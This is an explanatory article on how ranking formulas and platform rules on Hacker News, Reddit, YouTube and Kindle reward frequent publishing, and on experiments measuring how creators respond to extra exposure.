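# How ranking systems that reward output frequency shape what producers make

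## How a ranking can pay producers for frequent output

A ranking system puts items in order, which determines which ones people see first. Search engines rank web pages, video sites rank clips, online bookshops rank titles, and university committees rank researchers by their papers. A producer is whoever makes the ranked items, usually a person or a company, but it can also be an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks through software over many steps. A ranking signal is any measurable property of an item or a producer that the system uses to set the order, such as votes or sales. A recency signal is one that depends on how new an item is or appears to be, such as its date.

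Producers care about the order because exposure, the number of times a ranking shows an item to someone, is scarce. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* describes systems that sort hundreds of billions of pages to fill one first page of results. Even items that reach a front page get uneven attention. Hacker News is a site where users submit links, mostly about technology, and vote on them. For Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News*, software recorded the rank and votes of every story each minute for several months. On average, the story in first place drew 10.2 percent of all votes on the site, the one in tenth place 2.4 percent, and the one in fortieth place 0.4 percent. Part of that gap is due to merit, since better stories rise. But a higher position also brings more votes, and a few early votes can lift a story to where many more people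 can vote for it.

Frequency is the number of items a producer publishes per unit of time. A frequency reward is any gain in exposure, pay or standing that comes from publishing more often. Such a reward can exist even if the ranking does not measure frequency. The formulas of Hacker News and Reddit, for example, contain no term for it. The reward can arise because an item's score falls as it ages, because pay or standing depends on the number of items published, or because each item is another chance at a hit. Producers also publish more often because they believe in rewards that may not exist.

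### Scores that fall with age

The plainest case is a feed in order of time, newest on top. Each new post pushes the older ones down a place, so a producer's share of the places equals the producer's share of the posts. Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines*, write this as

N = K × (the producer's posting rate) / (everyone's posting rate)

where N is the average number of the top K places that the producer holds. With 10 of the day's 100 posts, a producer holds on average one of the top ten places. If the producer doubles to 20 posts while everyone else stands still, the figure rises to 1.8, and the extra places come out of other producers' share. The chance that at least one of the producer's posts is somewhere in the top ten grows more slowly, from about 65 to about 87 percent. For a producer who only needs each reader to come across one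 post, that second measure matters more, and by that measure the reward for volume runs out sooner.

In large feeds, impressions are seldom simply proportional to the number of posts. Before the Italian election of 2018, Hargreaves and colleagues set up six automated Facebook accounts that followed the same thirty political pages, and recorded what Facebook showed them every hour from 7 am to 7 pm for eight weeks. Impressions were not proportional to the number of posts a page had published, and only a small group of pages ever appeared in the top place. The study compared different pages and did not have any page change its posting rate, so it can't show what a page would have gained from an extra post.

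Sites where users vote on links mix age with popularity. Shirriff (2013), in *How ranking works*, gives the Hacker News formula from the site's published code:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Shirriff checked the formula against the live site by recording the rankings every minute and calculating each story's expected score. Most stories ranked where the formula placed them. The exceptions all ranked lower, which suggests penalties rather than a different formula. On average, about a fifth of front-page stories had a penalty. Social Protocols, using votes from 2023, gives the same two exponents.

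Age has a larger exponent than votes, so it soon outweighs them. A 26-hour-old story needs about 800 votes to tie with a two-hour-old story that has 11. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) shows the site's earlier code alongside the newer version. In the earlier code, the exponent on age was 1.4 and votes had no exponent, so the older story would have needed only about 150 votes. Whoever runs a ranking chooses how fast old work falls, and can change that without telling the people who make the work.

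Reddit's published formula has the same effect in a different way. For a story with more upvotes than downvotes, the rating is the base-ten logarithm of the difference, plus the posting time in seconds divided by 45,000. The constant appears in Reddit's own code, dated up to 2014, which *Reddit Algorithm in Ruby* (blairanderson, 2014) reproduces with its licence. Since 45,000 seconds is twelve and a half hours, a story needs ten times the net votes of one posted twelve and a half hours later to rank equally with it. *Deriving the Reddit Formula* (Miller, 2015) points out that no story's rating ever goes down. Newer stories start with higher ratings instead, which produces the same order as if the older stories' ratings had decayed.

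An item's half-life is the time its ranking score takes to fall by half through age alone. On Reddit, this is about 3.8 hours once the logarithm is undone. *How the Lobsters front page works* (Raykar, 2026) draws on the open code of Lobsters, a smaller site for links about computing, to show that a story there needs ten times the votes to offset each 22 hours of age. That gives a half-life of about 6.6 hours. Hacker News has no single half-life because its discount slows as a story ages. A brand-new story loses half its score in just under an hour, while a day-old story takes another twelve hours.

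These formulas reward frequent posting even though they don't include it as a variable, because a producer who publishes one story a week has nothing recent on the page for most of that week.

### When only the latest item counts

How much this is worth depends on the half-life, and a small model makes the dependence exact. Suppose that people judge a producer by the latest item alone. *RedQueen* (2016), a paper on when to post in a social network, makes a similar simplification: it measures a producer's visibility by the place of the most recent post in a follower's feed and ignores everything older. Let the freshness of an item be 1 at publication and halve with every half-life h, so that at age a it is 2^(−a/h). A producer who publishes at regular intervals of length T always has a latest item somewhere between age 0 and age T. Averaging the freshness over that interval gives

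average freshness = h / (T ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

where ln 2 is about 0.693. Multiply by the quality of the items and the result is the producer's average score. Now compare someone who publishes every day at quality 4 with someone who publishes every week at quality 10.

| Half-life | Daily producer, quality 4 | Weekly producer, quality 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 2 days | 3.4 | 3.8 |
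| 7 days | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| 30 days | 4.0 | 9.2 |

The daily producer scores higher when the half-life is below about 1.7 days, despite making much worse work, and the weekly producer scores higher when it is above that. When the half-life is very short compared with the interval, as it would be for both producers on Reddit, average freshness is close to h/(T ln 2), so the score depends on quality divided by interval. The daily producer then scores 2.8 times as high, because 4 per day is 2.8 times 10 per week. When the half-life is very long, freshness stays near 1 for both producers, so their scores depend almost entirely on quality.

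The assumption that only the latest item counts reduces the advantage of frequent output. If older items keep their faded scores and the ranking adds up all of a producer's items, the total is quality × h/(T ln 2) for any half-life, and the daily producer leads by 2.8 to 1 even when items take a month to lose half their score. A channel whose back catalogue still draws viewers is closer to this case. A slow discount therefore protects the careful weekly producer only where new items displace a producer's own old ones.

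The model omits two factors, so it is not a forecast. The first is how score translates into exposure. On a page where first place draws four times the votes of tenth, a small lead in score can bring a large lead in readers. The second is marginal cost, the cost of producing one more item. Six extra items a week may cost more than the added exposure is worth, and a producer who sees that will keep publishing weekly whatever the half-life is.

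### Pay and standing that count items

Some rewards depend directly on the number of items produced. A website may pay writers a flat fee per article, and a hiring committee may look at how many papers a candidate has published. These rewards need not depend on an item's age or exposure. A ten-year-old paper can still add one to a candidate's count, and an unread article earns the same flat fee as a widely read one, as long as the editor accepts it.

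If a producer receives a fee of 50 dollars per item and the next item costs 30 dollars to make, it is worth making. Further items remain worth making until the cost of the next one exceeds 50 dollars or someone refuses to count it. A fee per item also favours dividing work up, because a producer who can cut one piece into three at little extra expense triples the count with no more research or writing. A payer who wants to avoid this has to measure something that division leaves unchanged, such as total reading time, or count only a producer's best few items, so that a tenth item adds nothing unless it is better than one of those.

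### Extra chances of a hit

When success depends partly on luck, producers who put out more items have more chances to succeed. Social Protocols describe a story that users submitted to Hacker News three times within two days. The first two submissions received 6 votes between them and the third received 437. The story was the same each time, but different people happened to be looking in the first minutes. Those minutes matter so much on Lobsters because, according to Raykar's reading of its code, the ranking uses the logarithm of votes, so going from none to 100 lifts a story far more than going from 1,000 to 1,100.

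If each item independently has the same chance p of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit in n items is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 2 percent, a producer who publishes weekly has about a 65 percent chance of at least one hit in a year. A producer who publishes daily has the same chance when p is only 0.29 percent. Publishing seven times as often can therefore make up for items that are about one-seventh as likely to succeed, even if the ranking has no recency signal.

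In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) use a smoother version of this in their model of competing producers. The model divides each user's traffic among producers in proportion to how many items each has made, weighted by how well those items suit the user. An extra item therefore always brings its producer some extra traffic, taken from other producers.

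The argument fails when a producer's items do not succeed or fail independently. If one item misses because the producer has little to offer, the next will probably miss for the same reason, so a run of failures is evidence about the producer, not just bad luck. A ranking can also limit the benefit of extra items. Google's guide to its search ranking systems describes one system that generally limits any site to two listings among the top results and another that removes near-duplicates. The social network X published ranking code in May 2026, and according to an unofficial summary by dicemanorama (2026), a post's score shrinks with each further post by the same author, down to a floor. Where rules like these take effect, a producer's additional items compete mostly with that producer's other items.

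Google also tries persuasion. Its advice to website owners lists, as a warning sign, producing many pages on many different subjects in the hope that a few will do well in search (Google, 2022). This is the lottery strategy, and Google probably would not warn against it if nobody found it tempting.

### A reward that producers only believe in

Producers see their results but seldom the formula, so they make what they think the ranking rewards. Website owners, for example, often change the date on an old page, hoping it will rise in search results. According to Search Engine Journal, John Mueller of Google told them this would not work and gave the example of weather pages, whose dates change all day without any gain in rank. CMSWire quotes Christian Velitchkov, co-founder of Twiz, as saying that writers who only change dates have created a superstition.

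Such a belief could easily survive without being true. Suppose someone had rewritten the headline of that Hacker News story before its third submission. When the story went from 6 votes to 437, they would have had good reason to credit the new headline, but they would have been wrong. People who re-date a page also often improve it at the same time, which makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the new date.

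Google's advice does not quite settle whether changing a page's date helps it rank, since a search company has its own reasons to discourage the habit. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Only Update The Date When Significantly Updating The Content* reports the advice but concedes that changing the date might work anyway. Even if the belief is false for Google, it may be true for other rankings. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) added invented publication dates to otherwise unchanged passages and asked seven language models to rank them. All seven moved the newer-looking passages up. Whether the belief is true affects how much producers publish less than one might expect, because a producer may work weekends to satisfy a rule that does not exist.

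### Why newness is often worth rewarding

Age discounts can serve users well. Someone who searches for "earthquake" on an ordinary day probably wants advice on preparing for one, according to Google's guide, but someone who searches for it an hour after an earthquake wants the news. Google therefore gives freshness more weight in searches about current events than in searches for the meaning of a word. The case for age discounts is stronger in software, where an old version of a program may contain a security hole that attackers already know about. A ranking that sent people to that version because it had gathered more praise over the years would harm them.

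Newness can be worth rewarding even when old stories are as good as ever, because visitors may have already read them. Miller's derivation of the Reddit formula assumes a visitor who reloads the page at random moments and gets no value from a story already seen. The chance that this visitor has not been back since a story appeared falls exponentially with the story's age. Multiplying that chance by the balance of likes over dislikes and taking the logarithm gives nearly the formula that Reddit published, which lacks only a term dividing by the total number of votes.

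The same derivation shows which visitors and producers a given half-life favors. Reddit's constant suits a visitor who returns every 5.43 hours. For readers who return once a week, the derivation gives a half-life of nearly five days, at which the weekly producer in the table above comfortably beats the daily one. A site that sets its discount to suit its most frequent visitors rewards producers for publishing frequently. Miller concedes that such a formula also pushes exceptionally good stories down too quickly.

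Newcomers benefit as well. XRPL Commons' *How Ranking Works*, written for the users of a small news site, defends the site's age discount by arguing that without it, a single popular post could stay on the front page for days and discourage anyone from submitting another. The site's operators want some reward for frequent posting because the site depends on submissions.

### Adaptation, gaming and Goodhart's law

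Adaptation is any change in what a producer makes, or when they publish it, in response to a ranking. It can be harmless, as when a journalist publishes in the morning because that is when readers are there. Gaming is adaptation that raises a ranking signal without raising what the signal was meant to measure.

The code of Lemmy, open-source software for running link-sharing sites, guards against a clear case of gaming. Its ranking function divides the logarithm of a post's votes by a power of its age plus two hours. By that formula alone, a post with one vote and a date 1.9 hours in the future would score about 38, while a brand-new post with a thousand votes would score less than 1. A comment in the code warns that people could use a future date to keep a post on top permanently, and the function gives any post with a future date a score of zero (Lemmy, 2023). A false date misleads readers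 about how new the post is, so using one is gaming under any definition.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Its usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. When a recent update brings no reward in itself, developers mostly update an app because something needs fixing, so the date is decent evidence that someone is maintaining the app. Once a ranking favours recent updates, some developers update in order to rank, and the date becomes weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on the effort needed to raise the signal. A measure can survive being a target when the easiest way to improve it is still to do the real work, but a date is a weak signal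 because changing one takes almost no effort.

The definition of gaming can be hard to apply to actual cases. If an author cuts a 900-page novel into three volumes and publishes them four months apart, whether this is gaming depends on what the ranking signal is meant to measure. It games a signal that counts titles to measure how much an author has written, because the author gets credit for three titles with the same 900 pages. For a recency signal meant to show readers what they could not have read before, the answer depends on when the author finished the manuscript. If the author finishes each volume shortly before publishing it, the split doesn't game the signal, because every volume is new and readers get the first one eight months sooner than they would have got the whole novel. If the whole novel was ready in January and the author held back two volumes to get later publication dates,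 the split is gaming, because it only made readers wait longer. The author's motive doesn't settle the question, since the author may have had the ranking in mind in both cases.

The size of a bug-fix release is a poor measure of its value, because a one-line change can close a security hole and a ten-thousand-line change can help nobody. If the recency signal was meant to track whether someone maintains the app, a real fix improves both the maintenance and the signal, so a developer who hurries it out because of the ranking has adapted without gaming. A developer who has five fixes ready and releases one a week is gaming the ranking, even though each fix is real, because users have to wait for repairs so that the app's last-update date stays recent. People outside the company can't easily tell this schedule from the work of a developer who finds one bug a week.

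Google's guidance gives the clearest rule for putting a new date on an old article. Google (2019) tells publishers that a substantially changed article may deserve a fresh date, but that they should not artificially freshen a story without adding significant information or having some other compelling reason. Changing only the date is a token update, and it is gaming where the ranking uses the date. Where Mueller is right and the ranking ignores the date, the attempt at gaming fails, but the false date can still mislead readers because Google sometimes shows dates beside its results.

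The remaining hard case is an author who rereads an old article line by line, finds every statement still correct, and changes only the date. Google's view, as reported by Search Engine Roundtable, is that "still valid in 2023" is not a significant update. That is right if the date is meant to show when the information was new. But a reader who wants to know whether a guide to tax forms or drug doses still holds learns something from the new date, and the author did real work to supply it. The case is hard because the page looks the same whether the author checked it carefully or not at all.

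## What video creators believe is rewarded, and how they respond to exposure

YouTube tells creators that they do not need to upload every day, or even every week. In its FAQ, the company says that growth in views across uploads is not correlated with the time between them. It also studied thousands of channels that had taken a break and found no correlation between the length of the break and the change in views. It encourages creators to rest when they need to, to avoid burnout. On a separate page, YouTube lists two goals for its recommendation system, neither of which refers to upload frequency: helping viewers find videos they want to watch, and keeping them satisfied in the long term.

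Many creators believe that YouTube rewards frequent uploads, and the company's answers give them some reason to. YouTube lists "Uploading less frequently than usual" among the most common causes of a fall in traffic from recommendations.

These statements can all be true. Suppose every video on a channel gets 10,000 views, however long the gap since the last one. Views then don't change from one upload to the next, which fits what YouTube reports. But the channel gets 520,000 views a year from one upload a week and 1.04 million from two, and the creator's income depends on what the whole channel earns.

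The finding about breaks also doesn't rule out harm. If every break, long or short, reduced a channel's views by a tenth, the length of the break would not correlate with the loss. Channels also choose their own breaks, and those with a strong back catalogue can most safely take long ones, which could hide some harm. YouTube gives no figures for either finding, so outsiders can't check how much harm the findings could have missed.

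Access to advertising revenue through the YouTube Partner Program also depends on totals. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, new channels will need 8,000 qualified watch hours or 20 million qualified views of Shorts, YouTube's short videos, to join from 1 February 2027, double the old thresholds. If each video draws 1,000 views of four minutes, a channel needs 120 videos to reach 8,000 hours. Uploading twice as often gets it there in half the time, even if the ranking ignores frequency.

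YouTube's description of how it treats failed videos also makes extra uploads look low-risk. The company says one video that does badly does not drag down the rest, because its systems rely more on signals about each video and its audience. If so, the creator of a failed upload loses only the work that went into it. The exception is a channel whose viewers stop watching most of what it offers them, which may well happen if its creator uploads many weak videos. A successful upload can also add views to older videos, since a new episode of a series often sends people back to earlier ones.

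### Why creators doubt the company

Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, gave a fuller account of the ranking in an interview the company published in September 2026. According to PPC Land, the system builds a separate ranking for each viewer when they open the app, using watch history, the time of day and the device. The weights differ between viewers, and for the same viewer at different times. Some videos peak on their first day, while others reach most of their audience a month or more after upload, so creators have no single half-life to plan around.

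Beaupré also described a creator who thought one viewer was missing recent uploads. With the viewer's permission, staff checked the logs and found that YouTube had recommended the uploads 19 times without the viewer noticing. Anyone who saw only the missing views would probably have blamed the ranking. Subscribers are less attentive than creators tend to assume, since they click on perhaps 10 percent or less of the recommendations they get for a channel's videos.

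The interview included no data, and the interviewer was a YouTube employee. In the comments, one creator reported that overall views had dropped by about 65 percent over several months as recommendations narrowed to existing subscribers. Another wrote that subscribers who had asked for every notification were getting none. These reports are unverified, but they show that the company's reassurance doesn't convince creators whose own data contradict it.

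A creator can find out how a month off affects a channel's views only by taking one. Missing four weekly uploads at 10,000 views each loses 40,000 views, even if the ranking system doesn't penalize the channel afterwards. If views are still low when the creator returns, YouTube's advice is that the audience may need time to "warm up" again. So for some weeks the creator can't tell a temporary dip from a lasting penalty. Someone with rent to pay will often find it safer to keep uploading, even when tired, and so won't learn whether a break would have hurt the channel.

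### The reported turn towards newer Shorts

In the autumn of 2025 some creators concluded that YouTube had raised the reward for new uploads. Mario Joos, who advises some of the largest channels on how to hold viewers' attention, had spent weeks trying to explain a dip across his clients. He found that Shorts older than 28 to 30 days were getting far fewer impressions than before, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Shorts Algorithm May Now Favor Fresh Over Evergreen*. PPC Land's *YouTube creators report drops in Shorts viewership after September algorithm change* dates the start of the drop at seven major Shorts channels to 7 September. Views of newer Shorts held up, which masked the decline in each channel's total until Joos filtered for older videos.

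Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads* (2025) quotes Tim Chesney, a creator with two billion views, as saying the change pushes creators to "produce more instead of better". Joos made the same complaint and saw the change as an attempt to compete with TikTok.

YouTube has not confirmed any change. Joos called his account a working theory, and some creators who read it had seen no drop. He chose the seven channels from those he could see and withheld their names. Recorded views can also fall for reasons unrelated to ranking. An earlier drop, in August 2025, seems to have come from the way YouTube counted views in browsers with ad blockers, according to Search Engine Journal. Still, it would be a strange coincidence for seven channels to lose views in the same month, and only on their older videos, without some change on YouTube's side.

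If the cut-off is real, it weakens a creator's incentive to make Shorts with lasting appeal, but not the incentive to make Shorts with immediate appeal. A Short that draws 1,000 views a day for as long as YouTube recommends it would collect 365,000 views in a year without a cut-off and 30,000 with one. A creator would therefore no longer gain extra views from making a Short that people would still enjoy next summer. But a Short that draws 2,000 views a day instead of 1,000 would still collect twice as many in total, so Chesney goes too far when he says that the change makes improving one's content irrelevant.

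A shorter life doesn't by itself make another Short more worthwhile, because some are no longer worth filming if each earns a twelfth of what it used to. But people who open the Shorts feed keep swiping, so the views that old clips lose probably pass to new ones, which then earn more in their first month. That would fit Joos's data, where newer uploads masked the decline. The push towards volume comes from this shift, which moves views from creators who rely on a back catalogue to those who post often. Breaks also become more damaging, since a channel that goes 30 days without an upload has nothing left inside the window.

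Tubefilter compares this with an earlier change, in the 2010s, when YouTube made watch time its most important metric. Some individual creators prospered, but overall the change seemed to favour media companies with the resources to post long videos every day, even though the metric did not include how often a channel posted.

### Busier channels grow faster

The largest public comparison of channel growth by upload frequency is the *YouTube Upload Frequency Study* (2026) by vidIQ, a company that sells software to YouTube creators. It covers 10.2 million channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, groups them by average monthly uploads from April 2025 to March 2026, and gives each group's median growth.

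| Uploads per month | Channels | Median monthly growth in views | Median monthly growth in subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 1.89 million | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 | 2.55 million | 0.89% | 0.10% |
| 4 to 7 | 1.95 million | 1.32% | 0.39% |
| 8 to 11 | 1.11 million | 1.70% | 0.63% |
| 12 or more | 2.71 million | 2.18% | 0.91% |

Channel growth is higher at each step up in publishing frequency. vidIQ says this is a correlation and that larger, healthier channels may have more resources to publish often.

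Growth could cause frequent uploads, rather than the other way around. A channel with rising views earns more, so its owner can hire an editor or give up another job, and has good reason to make the next video. When views stagnate, owners lose heart and upload less. Many of the channels with less than one upload a month are probably ones that their owners have half abandoned. If growth does drive uploads, the table would look the same even if uploading more didn't help any channel grow. Beaupré described the same confusion of cause and effect when discussing the length of videos.

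Other features of the comparison can also make frequent uploading look more effective than it is. A fashionable subject may both help a channel grow quickly and give it plenty to film. The 1,000-subscriber minimum excludes everyone who uploaded daily and never found an audience, the failures a beginner would most need to know about. vidIQ also counts a Short and a long video as one upload each, so the most frequent uploaders may differ from the others mainly in format.

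Channels in the top group upload at least four times as often as those with one to three videos a month, but their views grow only 2.45 times as fast. Even if uploading more often caused all of the faster growth, the returns would be diminishing. A creator deciding whether to quadruple their output would want to know how much time and money the extra videos take.

YouTube's and vidIQ's claims are compatible. YouTube refers to growth from one upload to the next, while vidIQ refers to growth per month, and a channel that uploads more often has more of those intervals in a month. Neither claim shows what would happen to a given channel if its owner changed the upload schedule.

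### What creators do with extra exposure

Platforms can directly test whether exposure makes creators produce more, as the backwards explanation requires, by assigning exposure at random. Hu, Huang and Zhang's *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* analyses such an experiment, which ran from 18 March to 1 April 2022 on a large, TikTok-like Asian short-video platform. It involved creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99 percent of the platform's creators. The platform gave videos by 480,048 randomly chosen small creators a higher weight in its ranking and left the weight unchanged for another 480,353.

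The favoured group got 265.65 percent more exposure than the others, or about 3.7 times as much, and gained almost four times as many new followers. They uploaded 5.87 percent more videos. If every doubling of exposure has the same effect, each one raises output by about 3 percent. They also posted 37 percent more replies to comments per video.

Small creators who already had an audience added more videos than the rest, and Hu and colleagues conclude that extra traffic works best on them. But these creators were already uploading more than ten times as much, so their percentage increase was smaller, at around 3 percent against 6 percent for the others.

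Quality did not measurably fall. Likes and comments per view stayed about the same, and shares rose slightly. However, Hu and colleagues divide likes by "valid" views, the roughly 78 percent that lasted beyond a certain time. If a creator's extra videos were so dull that people swiped them away at once, those views would not be counted and the like rate would hold steady. The figures also cover only the 182,753 creators who uploaded anything, less than a fifth of the sample. They rule out a large fall in quality among the videos that people stayed to watch.

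This response is far too weak to explain vidIQ's table. If uploads rose 3 percent with every doubling of exposure, at any scale, a creator would need tens of trillions of times the exposure before uploading four times as often. The extrapolation is unrealistic, but it shows that quick reactions to traffic can't be the main reason growing channels upload more. Slower reactions might be. The experiment's fortnight was too short for someone to leave a job, build a studio or give up on a channel, and the creators did not know they were in an experiment.

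What creators watch can also affect how much they produce. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on one of the world's largest video-sharing platforms, where many people both watch and upload. The platform stopped recommending some of the most popular creators to one group of users. According to co-author Tat Chan's summary, these users watched 1.34 percent less and uploaded 2.71 percent more videos of their own, even though the platform had not ranked their videos higher or added any other reward for uploading. The team's model treats watching and producing as alternatives, so a less appealing feed leaves more time for filming. Videos by lesser-known people may also look easier to match.

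### Going viral, and three friendly comments

*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) finds a far larger effect, using more than two billion Reddit posts from 2005 to 2022. Reddit is well suited to studying attention because it pays most users nothing and most are anonymous, so attention is nearly all they can get from a post. Srinivasan counted a post as viral if it received at least 21 upvotes, which put it in the top fifth. He measured how often users posted in the 30 days before and after their first viral post, then compared this with the same figures for randomly chosen users around an ordinary post.

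Users who went viral posted 183 percent more per day over the following month. That was from a base of only 0.037 posts a day, or one every 27 days, so the increase came to about two extra posts in the month. The average score of their posts did not change. Getting 21 upvotes had about the same effect as getting more than 500. Srinivasan calls this a concave response, meaning that the first signs of attention have a large effect and further ones add little.

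Among about 9,000 TikTok creators, posting increased 190 percent from a base of 0.24 videos a day, and likes per view also rose. The TikTok result is harder to interpret because creators who go viral there may reasonably hope to earn money.

These estimates may be too high, however, because going viral is not random. Someone with a new camera may post ten times in a week, and ten posts are more likely to include a hit than one, so the burst of posting would have helped cause the success. Srinivasan argues that a steady gain in skill does not explain the pattern, because posting jumps the day after the hit and then fades. But a burst of enthusiasm would also rise and fade, and posting rises slightly in the two days before the viral post.

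Srinivasan's field experiment avoids this problem. He set up more than a thousand Reddit accounts and used them to leave short, positive comments, written by a language model, on randomly chosen posts in twelve forums on topics such as cats and odd photographs. Users who got three comments published about 15 percent more posts in the next week than users who got none, but those who got six published no more than usual.

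The most likely explanation is that six comments looked suspicious. They drew more downvotes than the sets of three, and replies to them were 61 percent more likely to include accusations that the commenters were bots, although such accusations were rare in both groups. Users also posted more when other readers showed less dislike for the comments they had received. Srinivasan arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, so it is less well supported than the comparison he had planned. He had also hoped to treat 100,000 users, but Reddit kept banning his accounts, and they posted only about 6,000 comments. That is enough for fewer than a thousand users per group if the groups were equal in size, so neither the 15 percent estimate nor the zero is very precise.

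Srinivasan concludes that if the first bits of attention matter most, a site can benefit from showing readers some weak posts, because the people who made them will stay and some will later make good ones. The video experiments measured how much viewing this can give up. When the platform that Hu and colleagues studied removed half of the small creators' videos from some viewers' feeds, those viewers watched 0.33 percent more on average, though the most active viewers watched less.

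### A boost that most people never felt

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports another experiment, run in September 2021 on 4.87 million users of Twitter, now X. For a third of them, Twitter multiplied the ranking score of every tweet by 16 for about two weeks. Over the next two weeks, the boosted users wrote an average of 0.66 more tweets than the others, who averaged 38.26, an increase of 1.7 percent. Most users did not change their behaviour significantly.

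The experiment doesn't show that most people are indifferent to attention, because most boosted users got hardly any more of it. Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, replies and retweets during the experiment, compared with 269 for the others, but the median was 8 in both groups. At the 75th percentile, boosted users received 46 and the others 40. A small number of accounts collected nearly all of the extra engagement. Users could not see how often Twitter showed their tweets, so the other boosted users had no noticeable sign of the boost.

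Mummalaneni and colleagues therefore also estimate how much each user responds to one more like, reply or retweet. A simple calculation gives 0.0015 extra tweets per engagement, while a model that lets the response vary by user gives an average of 0.042, nearly thirty times as much. The gap is probably because the simple calculation gives more weight to the accounts that gained the most engagement, and one more like may matter less to an account with thousands than to one with eight. The second model's median is only 0.009, and its estimate is negative for at least a quarter of users.

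### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Study | What changed | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | About 3.7 times the exposure for two weeks | +5.87% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Fewer popular creators in the user's own feed | +2.71% |
| Srinivasan, Reddit | First post with 21 or more upvotes | +183% |
| Srinivasan, TikTok | First viral video in the data | +190% |
| Srinivasan, experiment | Three added comments | about +15% |
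| Srinivasan, experiment | Six added comments | none |
| Mummalaneni and colleagues | Ranking scores multiplied by 16 for two weeks | +1.7% |

Much of the spread between 1.7 and 183 percent comes from how often people were already posting. Two extra posts a month nearly triple the output of someone who posts once every 27 days. The Twitter users added 0.66 tweets in two weeks, or about 1.4 a month, but they were already writing more than 80 a month. The two responses are fairly close in number of posts added.

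The studies also differ in whether producers could tell that anything had happened. People whose Reddit posts become popular can see the upvotes, and someone who gets three comments on a cat picture can easily notice them. The platform experiments changed a weight inside a ranking, which producers could notice only through viewers' reactions. Many small creators on the Asian platform had so few viewers that they may not have noticed even 3.7 times as many.

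Timing also matters, because Srinivasan's viral effect is strongest just after the hit and then fades. Hu and colleagues measured output during the extra traffic, while Mummalaneni and colleagues measured it only after the boost had ended, when some of the excitement had presumably worn off.

The results of the large randomised experiments are closer than they appear in the table once they are put on the same scale. Each doubling of exposure increased the number of videos on the Asian platform by about 3 percent, and each doubling of average engagement increased the number of tweets by about 1 percent. In an earlier Facebook experiment that Srinivasan cites, 10 percent more feedback led to 0.7 percent more posts, or about 5 percent per doubling. For an ordinary producer over a few weeks, a response of a few percent per doubling is better supported than the viral estimates, though those may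 still be right for people who post rarely and have never had an audience.

### Exposure is not a reward for frequency

Under a frequency reward, producers get more exposure by making more. The experiments tested the reverse effect, changing how many people saw a producer's work and then counting what the producer made. A creator might upload more after a burst of attention because attention is pleasant, even on a platform that doesn't reward the extra uploads.

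Reddit comes close to that case. Srinivasan notes that following individual users matters little there, so someone who has gone viral has no strong reason to expect a larger audience next time. Upvotes on one post don't carry over to the next, yet people posted more after going viral. They may have believed that their next post would do well too.

The boosts on Twitter and on the Asian platform were different, because they applied to every item a producer published while they lasted. Each additional video by a favoured small creator also got the higher weight, so the gain from uploading another was larger than before. A creator who understood this had good reason to make as many videos as possible before the boost ended. The increase of 5.87 percent is therefore some evidence that creators react only weakly when another upload becomes more valuable. But no one had told these creators about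 the boost, and they had only two weeks to notice it. Creators who read on a trade site that YouTube now buries Shorts after 30 days may react much more strongly, whether or not the report is true.

The boosts also can't show what would happen if a platform boosted every producer because, as Mummalaneni and colleagues point out, multiplying every producer's score by 16 would leave the order unchanged.

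A platform would have to change how often people publish to measure the frequency reward itself. It could pick creators at random, pay half of them to upload twice as often for a year, and compare the total views of the two halves. A year would be long enough for tired creators' videos to get worse and for bored subscribers to leave, which a two-week trial would miss. The platform would also need to track channels outside the trial, because if people watch no more video than before, every view the busier half gains comes from other creators.

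## Launch windows and payment by the page on Kindle

Authors who publish on Kindle, Amazon's e-book platform, describe two rewards for frequent output. One is a launch window, a period after publication when readers can find a book more easily. The other is payment by the page from Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service that started in 2014 and lets readers borrow books for a monthly fee. *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Amazon renamed the service Kindle Plus in October 2026 but kept the rules and the price of $11.99. The two rewards can favour different choices, because even a short new title gets a launch window, while payment by the page depends on how much people read, however few the titles.

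### How a new book ranks

Amazon's *Sales Ranking* tells authors that a book's place on the best-seller lists depends on customer activity relative to other books. Recent activity counts for more, though Amazon considers the book's whole history. The page does not list a book's age as a factor, but it says that the ranks of new books may fluctuate more than those of older books with steady sales, and that one sale can noticeably lift a book that sells little. A new book can therefore climb on a few sales and fall just as quickly.

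Kindle Unlimited borrows also affect a book's sales rank. NovelRank's *Kindle Unlimited Borrows Affect Amazon Salesrank* describes a test with a single book, whose rank responded to Kindle Unlimited reading while it had no sales. According to Self-Publishing Advice's *amazon sales rank taming the algorithm*, Amazon counts a borrow toward rank immediately, however little the subscriber reads. That makes rank fairly easy to fake. Friedman, a publishing analyst, described click farms that could send an unknown title to first place in the paid Kindle chart, where real subscribers would then find it.

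### The 30-day cliff

Many authors believe that Amazon also directly penalises older books. In *Bad romance*, a 2018 report for The Verge, Jeong writes that one of the few things "known for certain" is that a book older than 30 days is likely to drop steeply in the charts and appear less often in recommendations. Jeong writes that the top earners hurry to release a new title every 30 days. Pesce, in *Rapid release, churn, and going above the trends*, gives the same figure from experience as an editor. Neither cites a measurement or a statement by Amazon, and Jeong also says that people can only guess how Amazon's systems decide which books to show.

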